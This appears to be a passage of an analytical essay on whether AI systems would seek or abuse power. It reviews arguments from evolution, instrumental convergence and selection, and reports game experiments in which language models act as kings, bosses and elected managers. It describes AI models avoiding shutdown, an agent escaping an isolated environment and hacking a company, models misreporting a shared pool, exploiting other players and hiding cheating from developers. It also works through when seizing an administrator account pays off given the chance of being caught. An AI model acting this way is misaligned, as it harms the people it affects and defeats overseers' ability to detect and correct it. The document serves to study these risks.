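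Researchers could test the two explanations by having people play a game for several weeks in which power never gains them anything. People who pay for power out of habit should gradually stop as they learn that it is useless, while those who enjoy power in itself should keep paying.

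## The argument that AI without status drives would not be corrupted by power

People who pay for power that is useless to them may have an evolved taste for it or a habit they learned growing up. Some scientists think AI systems will have neither, and so won't go wrong with power in the way people do. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. With the steps that its supporters tend to leave unstated, the argument runs:

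1. People seek and abuse power because natural selection gave them drives to do so.
2. AI systems don't go through natural selection.
3. They don't pick up such drives in any other way, unless developers build them in.
4. An agent without such drives has no reason to seek or abuse power.
5. So AI systems won't seek or abuse power unless developers build them to.

Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our own ancestors. Elephants show that they don't always go together. Male Asian elephants fight for dominance, while the females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and nobody supposes that the males are cleverer. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone. The trial that gave 500 men testosterone offers little support for that in people, but the argument depends only on the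 drive coming from something other than intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same case in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He writes that in human brains, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". He sees this combination as an accident of our history that engineers have no reason to repeat.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) applies the argument to large language models. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them feelings that steer them away from death. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness is often a sign of poison. A language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen thinks it has no motive of its own to survive or dominate.

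Even Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, agrees about where human corruption comes from. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he writes that a Friendly AI, meaning one with reliably good goals, would no more become corrupt than its transistors would start to bleed. People need a rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe because their brains are biased to make them believe it's for the good of the tribe when it isn't. An AI without that bias wouldn't need the rule. Yudkowsky worries instead about AI with the wrong goal. In an example of his that Heylighen retells, an AI meant to make people happy measures happiness by counting smiles, so it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. It would have to take control of everything to do that, whether or not it enjoyed doing so.

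Yudkowsky therefore accepts premise 1 but rejects the conclusion, without contradiction. Feathers help explain how birds fly, but planes fly without them. Similarly, an evolved drive could fully explain human tyrants even if other causes could also produce a tyrant.

According to Futurism, LeCun later wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". That requires engineers to succeed at something difficult, whereas the original argument required only that they not build in a drive to dominate. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and said that language models rely on fine-tuning (extra training after the main training) instead. His promise therefore doesn't cover the systems most people now use.

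### Power is useful for almost any goal

Many AI researchers think an AI could want control over people as a means to some other goal, much as a plumber asks for the keys to a building so that he can reach the pipes. That would make premise 4 false. They call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same useful means, such as money, access and staying switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," so even an AI with a simple task would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

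In the bribery condition, an AI without a status drive has an *S* of zero, because it takes no pleasure in having someone at its mercy. But it still has a *B* whenever control over people would help with its task. Diplomats in New York blocked people's driveways even though their *S* was probably about zero too.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals in the relevant sense. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that their goals are narrow and temporary, and that a model will stay idle forever if nobody prompts it. This describes chatbots better than the agents companies now build. As one commenter on the essay points out, agents do pursue goals, and can do so for longer and longer.

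Another commenter on Boudry's essay cites a recent incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The commenter argues that an AI needs no malice to do this, only great skill at pursuing its task. If that is right, the system gained unauthorized access because the access was useful, and explaining its behavior doesn't require a desire for rank. But a comment under an essay is weak evidence about why the system did it, and breaking into a company is different from abusing a position of authority.

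The best answer is that power may be useful to an AI and still not be worth the risk of taking it. Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of finishing a report by Friday. Taking over the administrator's account would raise that to 99%, but there is a 5% chance that someone would notice and shut the AI down. That lowers its chance of success to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, so it should leave the account alone. An AI trying to make as much money as possible has no such limit on what it can gain. If the account would let it make ten times as much, a 5% risk of a shutdown would be worth taking.

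Limited goals help less when the AI is unlikely to be caught. If the chance that someone notices falls to 0.5%, taking the account raises the chance of finishing the report to about 98.5%, so even the AI with the modest goal gains from it. A safer AI would treat taking the account as a failure in itself, which amounts to having a very large *M*. But an AI with a small *M* behaves the same way as long as it expects to be caught.

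Pinker thinks engineers wouldn't have to add *M* separately, because weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. He argues that an AI clever enough to take over a company would be clever enough to know that its owners didn't want that. It probably would, but Pinker also says that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. By that reasoning, an AI could understand its owners' wishes perfectly without sharing them.

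Heylighen objects that no real system could maximise a goal the way these scenarios describe. Just 30 yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in over a billion ways, so an AI could never work out the value of every outcome. This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser but a weaker one against instrumental convergence, because people can't do the calculation either, and they still notice that money and keys are useful.

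Even an AI that wanted power might not try to subjugate anyone. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on biology and game theory to argue that when all the agents involved are powerful, they often settle into arrangements other than subjugation. This is reassuring only while people remain powerful enough to be worth bargaining with.

To test premise 4, researchers could offer AI agents control over other people's work, and vary how much that control helps with the task and whether anyone appears to be watching. If agents take control only when it helps, power attracts them because it's useful. If they decline useful control even when nobody seems to be watching, that would support premise 4, or at least suggest that training has given them a large *M*. If they take control that is no use to them, as many people did in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, they must have acquired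 something like a taste for power.

### Learning from human writing

AI systems could get status drives from their training data. A language model learns by predicting human writing, much of which is about bosses, kings and people justifying their privileges. The model didn't evolve, but it might pick up human conduct around rank from writers who did. That would make premise 3 false. Yudkowsky's point about transistors wouldn't rule this out, because he said only that the tendency to be corrupted wouldn't appear in an AI spontaneously, and here the AI would have copied it from people.

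Heylighen agrees that language models absorb human values from text, and he finds this reassuring because it helps the models understand what people care about. But the same text also contains plenty of envy and ambition, so the models probably absorb some values we wouldn't want them to have.

Boudry replies that such a model would only look power-hungry, just as a chatbot that declares its love only looks as if it's in love. He says that deceivers in biology gain something by deceiving, whereas a deployed language model gains nothing. Under a strict definition of corruption, which requires someone to benefit himself, an AI with no interests couldn't be corrupt. But it could still harm people, for example by emptying a pension fund in imitation of treasurers in novels. Boudry accepts that the appearance of power-hunger can be worrying enough.

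His point does support a more practical answer, that developers can train the imitation away. If the model has no stake in behaving like a tyrant, nothing in it should resist the change. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that companies rush to update a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his spouse, and that some models have become so careful that users find them boring. People who write about tyrants also condemn them at least as often as they excuse them, so a model that learns about Nero's behavior from their writing also learns what people think of him.

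The Swiss leaders knew the right answer, but most of those who gained more power still fell short of their own standards. They had money to gain. An AI might have no comparable incentive to violate its standards, but an AI with a task to finish does have something to gain.

It's also uncertain how thorough the correction is. Boudry points out that thousands of years of breeding haven't entirely removed wolf behavior from dogs, which still bite occasionally. He thinks AI is different because people have controlled it from the beginning. But a language model first learns to predict all sorts of human conduct, and most of its training in how to behave comes afterwards, so some bad tendencies from the first stage may remain.

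Researchers could settle much of this by training two models in the same way, except that one never sees any writing about rulers, bosses or rank, and then giving both the same power over others. If only the ordinary model abuses that power, the abuse came from human writing. An easier test would give one model identical powers under different job titles. A model that imitates people should behave worse as a warlord than as a librarian, whereas one that takes power because it's useful should behave much the same in both roles.

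### What would competition breed?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes premise 2. He argues that AI systems go through natural selection, because companies and armies compete, copy the systems that work best and drop the rest. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks expects deceptive, power-seeking systems with weak moral constraints to beat their rivals.

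Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions but not that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs meek by putting down, or at least not breeding, those that attack people. Unlike blind selection, which favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, breeders select for the traits they want. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction, and at present people decide which AI systems to copy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that even when AI systems design their own successors, people can keep that control by deciding which systems get computing power.

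Competition between the breeders of AI needn't make it less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Boudry and Friederich mention Pan Am, whose security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They also acknowledge that domesticated AI wouldn't necessarily be safe, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army could do the same with AI.

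The comparison with dogs is weakest where breeders can't see what they are selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry answers that this was true of all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But an AI system, unlike a dog, may know that it is being tested and behave differently because of it.

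To see what tameness depends on, suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate systems behave well, 90 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when nobody can tell. The developers throw out the 90, then copy the remaining systems in proportion to how well they perform, and do the same in every later round.

- If secret misconduct makes a system perform 10% better, the secret offenders will outnumber the honest systems after about 47 rounds.
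- If it makes a system perform 10% worse, their numbers relative to the honest systems will halve about every seven rounds.

So breeding produces tame systems only if hidden misconduct doesn't improve the results the breeder sees. Companies release only a few models a year, so 47 rounds of market competition would take a long time. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies a much faster process, gradient descent, as the main form of selection acting on today's strongest systems. This training method repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. If hidden cheating raises the score, training could favour it without any help from the market, and the resulting model wouldn't be tame, though it might not be hungry for power.

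Boudry and Friederich think that stories about AI systems hiding their selfishness from breeders risk being circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has any selfishness to hide. That's a fair objection to Hendrycks if selection is the only source of selfishness. It fails if a model can get its initial selfishness from human writing, or if it hides what it's doing to further some other goal.

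Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control. According to an earlier paper by Müller and colleagues, summarised in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, even very simple digital systems reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in such conditions. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), however, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because AI systems that help people strengthen people's capacity to support them. Under other conditions, it favours no helpfulness.

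The disagreement is about how close AI systems are to evolving. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do it, but say this isn't evolution yet. Boudry thinks it's a long way from evolution, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve, which would give the two sides something to check.

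While people still control the copying, the best evidence would come from comparing how successive generations of commercial models behave when misconduct helps and the developers are unlikely to notice. Later generations should behave worse if Hendrycks is right, especially where competition is fiercest, and about the same or better if Boudry and Friederich are right. We can't find out which view is right from tests that the models can recognise as tests.

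## What language models do when given power over others

Researchers have started putting language models in charge of other models in games played for dollars or tokens. A model can probably tell that such a game isn't real, so its play may be a poor guide to what it would do in a company. But if a model exploits the players under it despite having no evolved drives, then either exploitation doesn't require a status drive or the model has learned one from human writing.

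### A game with bosses and kings

One of these games began as an experiment on people. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, gave groups of four people a shared pool of $120. Each person could take up to $30 from it, and the group split whatever was left equally. Taking was wasteful, because a player kept only $1 of every $3 she took. If she took *z* and the whole group took *Z*, she earned

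*z*/3 + (120 − *Z*)/4

Taking $3 therefore earned her $1 but reduced her share of the pool by 75 cents, a net gain of 25 cents. It also cost each of the other three players 75 cents.

In the basic version, all four players chose at the same time. In the boss version, three "workers" chose first, and the "boss" saw what they had taken before making her own choice. She still couldn't take more than $30. In the king version, the last player could take everything the three "peasants" had left behind.

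Cox and colleagues paired each version with a giving game that had the same payoffs. Players in the giving game started with $10 of their own, and every dollar they gave to the group tripled before the group shared it. A king could take what the others had given. Someone who cares only about money should get the same result in both games.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that human kings took an average of $18.16 in the taking game and 63 cents in the giving game. These amounts may not be on the same scale, because a king who gives nothing in the giving game is in the same position as one who takes $30 from the pool. But two other papers also found a difference between the games. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2013) found that groups with unequal power did significantly worse in the taking game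 than in the giving game. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) found that unequal power was also more harmful in the taking game when people played repeatedly.

This counts against the idea that people take whatever they can get away with, since a king could get away with taking the same amount in both games. It fits better with the view that people learn rules about what belongs to whom. A king may feel entitled to a pool that nobody earned, but not to money his subjects contributed themselves.

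### Twelve months with a king

Borah had language models play the taking game. All four players were copies of the same model, and they played up to 12 monthly rounds instead of one. At the end of each month, whatever was left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 was left, the pool was gone for good. A group that started with a full pool could take $60 a month indefinitely.

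Suppose the three peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. The king's choice then has these effects:

| King takes | King earns this month | Each peasant earns | Pool next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21 | $25 | $120 |
| $24 | $23 | $19 | $120 |
| $84 | $28 | $4 | $0 |

Taking everything earns the king $5 more than taking $24, but it ends the game. A king who takes $24 a month for 11 months and everything in the last month earns $281, ten times as much as one who takes everything in the first month. So as long as the peasants cooperate, even a completely selfish king should keep the pool full until the end.

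Borah also ran a version in which the king first announces how much is in the pool, and the peasants cannot check directly. The table shows how many of each model's five games lasted the full 12 months.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
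| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Borah turned off most of the random variation in the models' answers, so a model's five games were often nearly identical. For example, all five of Gemini's games with a king ended with the same total earnings. It's safer to treat the study as evidence from 11 participants than from 55 groups.

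The design does have an advantage over any study of people, because the same model played the king and the peasants, which rules out the explanation that greedier players rose to the top. In one game, GPT-4o-mini took an average of $14 as a peasant and $72 as the king. But peasants weren't allowed to take more than $30, so the difference may come from the opportunity rather than a change in how the model thinks. The same doubt applies to the Swiss leaders, whose extra power came with a more tempting option.

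### What the restrained rulers were doing

Borah describes GPT-4o as the most cooperative model. As king, it typically took about $15 a month for 11 months, then took about $75 in the last month. If the peasants had again left $84, that raised the king's earnings by $5 and cost each peasant $15. The model wrote beforehand that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" in the final month.

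The o3 model's restraint was just as calculated. In one game its peasants left $69 in the pool, and o3, as king, took exactly $9 because the remaining $60 was enough to refill it. It wrote that taking more would lower its own future payoffs. Both kings behaved much as a patient, selfish player would, so the survival of their pools isn't good evidence that they cared about the peasants.

A pool can also survive under a boss who takes more than her share. GPT-5 kept the pool going in all five games with a boss, but the boss took about $30 a month while each worker took about $9. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a month and each worker earns $18.75. Human raters classed 80% of the boss's written reasoning as prosocial, apparently because it was about keeping the pool going, which a selfish boss also has good reason to want.

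Gemini is the best candidate for a generous king. As king, it took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one month out of 12, although its peasants did so every month. But when Gemini could misreport the size of the pool, it took more than its share every month as king, its peasants never did, and the pool ran out after three months.

The kings played by the six models that Borah studied most closely announced a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 months. However, Borah's prompt had told the king that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value", which comes close to inviting a lie. Games in which the king could lie weren't significantly shorter than games with an ordinary king, but the players' earnings were significantly less equal.

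### Why did the pools collapse?

Incentives explain GPT-4o's behaviour in the last month, when a king gains by taking more and has nothing to lose later. They also help explain why limiting the boss to $30 made the pool last longer. Among the six closely studied models, it lasted 8.2 months on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The limit makes taking too much impossible, so it works even on a ruler who ignores consequences. Borah compares it to the penalties that real communities use to protect shared resources, but those only discourage people from taking too much.

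Many kings emptied the pool in the first few months, which cost them most of what they could have earned, so incentives don't explain their behavior. Some seem to have just played badly. GPT-4o-mini compared the payoffs from taking $78, $75 and $72 in the current month, took $72, and described the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount to regrow.

Llama's peasants took $15 each in the first month, and the king then took $60, the most a whole group can safely take from a full pool. The king may have treated the group's limit as its own. The next month the pool held only $30, and the peasants took $27 of it.

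These models could do the calculation when Borah asked for it directly, but they didn't always use that skill during the game. GPT-4o-mini always picked a sustainable amount in a separate test of 50 questions, and all six models chose the better long-term strategy at least 92% of the time.

The prompts may be partly to blame. Borah gave the players a formula for their payoff "this month", and his published prompts don't mention that a pool with less than $12 left would disappear. GPT-4o-mini's king may have expected its $6 to grow back slowly. Borah also didn't tell the players to maximise anything, though they often wrote that their goal was to maximise their payoff. A model given a payoff formula in a game will probably assume it's supposed to earn as much as it can, as a student in an experiment might.

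#### Peasants who expected the worst

In other games the peasants started the collapse. Peasants played by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often took as much as they could because they expected the king to take whatever they left. One o4-mini peasant used backward induction, working out the last month first and reasoning back from there, and concluded that everyone would take the maximum every month.

That conclusion is wrong if the king is selfish but competent. Suppose two months remain and the peasants have left $84. If the king takes it all, he earns $28 and then nothing. If he takes $24, he earns $23 now and starts the last month with a full pool. Even if each peasant then takes $30, he can take the remaining $30, which earns him another $10, for a total of $33. So the king should leave $60 in the pool, but the peasants destroyed it because they feared him.

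Their fear wasn't foolish if they expected a bad king, and o4-mini's king did take nearly everything that was left. But there wasn't much exploitation in those games, because the peasants had already taken from the pool and the four players ended up with fairly equal earnings. So counting every collapsed pool as an abuse of power would exaggerate how badly the kings behaved.

This also helps explain why GPT-5 did well with a boss and badly with a king. Its workers could take $9 each, knowing that the boss could take no more than $30, but they had no such assurance with a king. So unlimited power can do damage even before anyone misuses it, because of what people expect from it.

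#### Were the models imitating kings in books?

To test whether the titles mattered, Borah renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost at once in all five games, taking 98% of what was available each month, compared with 96% as king. GPT-4o still kept the pool going for 12 months and took 30% on average, the same as before.

The title made practically no difference for these two models, but neither had peasants who grabbed everything out of fear. GPT-5 did, and a model trained on a lot of text about tyrants might trust "Agent D" more than it trusts a king, so running the same test on GPT-5 would be more informative.

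The test with a neutral name makes it less likely that the models were acting out a story about a wicked king, but a neutral name can't remove everything a model has learned from people. Economists have written about shared pools for decades, and a model may recognise the game and play it as people in those studies did, or as economists say a selfish player would.

The comparison with human kings doesn't settle this either, because one of Borah's figures for human players can't be right. He reports that human peasants left an average of $13.41 in the pool, but three peasants who can take at most $30 each must leave at least $30. He also reports that GPT-4o's king took about as much in the first month as human kings did, while Llama's and GPT-4o-mini's took three or four times as much. Until someone works out what these figures measure, it's hard to say which models behaved like people.

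### Campaigning for the manager's job

Borah's kings did nothing to get their power, but in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when they can compete for it. In their Hierarchical Game, five players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to give to a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the players share it equally. A player gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token she gives, so a selfish player gives nothing, but everyone ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives all 20.

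One player is the manager, who sees what each of the others gave and can punish or reward them. For each token the manager spends, another player loses or gains three. In most versions, the players elect a manager every five rounds and can send each other private messages.

Selfish models contributed much more often when a manager could punish them. Copies of Grok contributed only 16% of the time without a manager or any messages, but always did with a manager. Copies of Qwen never contributed without a manager and did so between 56 and 76% of the time with one, though they kept promising more than they gave.

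#### Deals for a paid post

Seyedin and colleagues then paid the manager five tokens a round and counted how often players offered private deals. The table shows offers per 100 turns.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Pay thus brought three models into deal-making that had avoided it before. Qwen's offers more than doubled, while Claude's rose only slightly.

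Not all of these offers were corrupt. In one of Seyedin and colleagues' examples, Claude promises to reward players who cooperate and asks for a vote, which is an ordinary campaign promise. In another, Qwen offers to give ten tokens if the other player does the same, without mentioning votes. The researchers haven't yet checked their categories against human judgment, and they admit that a deal can be hard to classify as leadership or corruption. Players fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end, and voters broke them slightly more often than managers did.

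Claude and Qwen may have made offers when the post was unpaid because a manager can profit from the job even without a salary. If she gets the other four players to give 20 tokens each instead of 10, she gains 12.8 tokens a round, more than twice the salary of the paid post. Deals also became less common when the manager had to pay three tokens a round for the post, as we'd expect if the models wanted the job for what it brought them rather than for power itself.

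#### Broken promises when punishment is anonymous

In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues varied what players could see about punishment. Usually everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. In the anonymous version, a punished player saw only that it had lost tokens. The table shows how often players gave less than they had promised, for the four models the researchers list as participants.

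| Model | Everyone sees punishments | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.4% |
| Grok | 0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest, but the increases are tiny. Each model played five games of 20 rounds, so a rate of 2% means at most ten broken promises, and the paper doesn't report how much the rate varies between games.

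The experiment also doesn't test whether power corrupts a model when nobody is watching. The manager could see what everyone gave in both versions, so anonymity didn't reduce scrutiny of the workers. It mainly protected the manager from having to justify punishments, but the researchers measured broken promises rather than unfair punishments. A better test would compare how often managers punish players who have done nothing wrong when the managers have to explain themselves and when they don't.

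The paper shows little sign that managers misused their power to punish. In six pairings where the manager was one model and the group was another, the managers gave no punishments or rewards. This isn't strong evidence of good character, because each pairing had only two games and managers had to spend tokens to punish.

#### Why did nobody lose an election?

When all the players were copies of the same model, they never replaced the manager in 27 elections. Groups with several different models replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections. Seyedin and colleagues compare this with human leaders who stay in power too long.

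But copies of Claude had little reason to replace their manager with another copy, which would probably manage in the same way. Some players voted for challengers, but those votes were usually too scattered for anyone to win. That could be a weakness of elections among AI systems, but it doesn't show that the managers were trying to stay in power. To test that, researchers would have to give managers a way to avoid losing, such as canceling an election or threatening the voters.

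### Exploitation without a wish to rule

These games count against the claim that an agent without evolved drives has no reason to abuse power. GPT-4o, playing the king, took the peasants' money in the last month when it gained by doing so. In its written reasoning, it discussed payoffs and didn't mention being above anyone. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice, but this choice doesn't require a status drive, since a payoff formula and an opportunity seem to have been enough.

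The games don't show that models want power. Borah gave his kings their position, and Seyedin and colleagues told their players, "Maximize your own total earnings," so a player who campaigned for a paid post was following instructions. The results still give some reason for concern, because companies also give AI agents goals and rarely list everything the agents mustn't do to achieve them.

Taking from the pool also wasn't corruption in the strict sense, because Borah told his kings they could take everything. Researchers could first ask a model what a responsible king should take, as Bendahan and colleagues did with their leaders. If the model answered $15 and then took $72, it would have violated its own standard.

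A model's preference for power would be easier to test than a person's. Researchers could tell a model to earn as much as possible, then offer to sell it the right to decide what another player gets, as in Pikulina and Tergiman's game. If the model kept paying after showing that it understood the cost, it would have a preference that its instructions couldn't explain.

The results could also change with newer models. Seyedin and colleagues say they tested the strongest generally available model from each family, but their GPT-4o is older than the GPT-5 in Borah's study. However, GPT-5 was no safer as a king than GPT-4o. It did better on several of the separate reasoning tests than some of the models whose pools collapsed, but its pool still collapsed after about four months. We therefore can't assume that more capable models will be more restrained with power.
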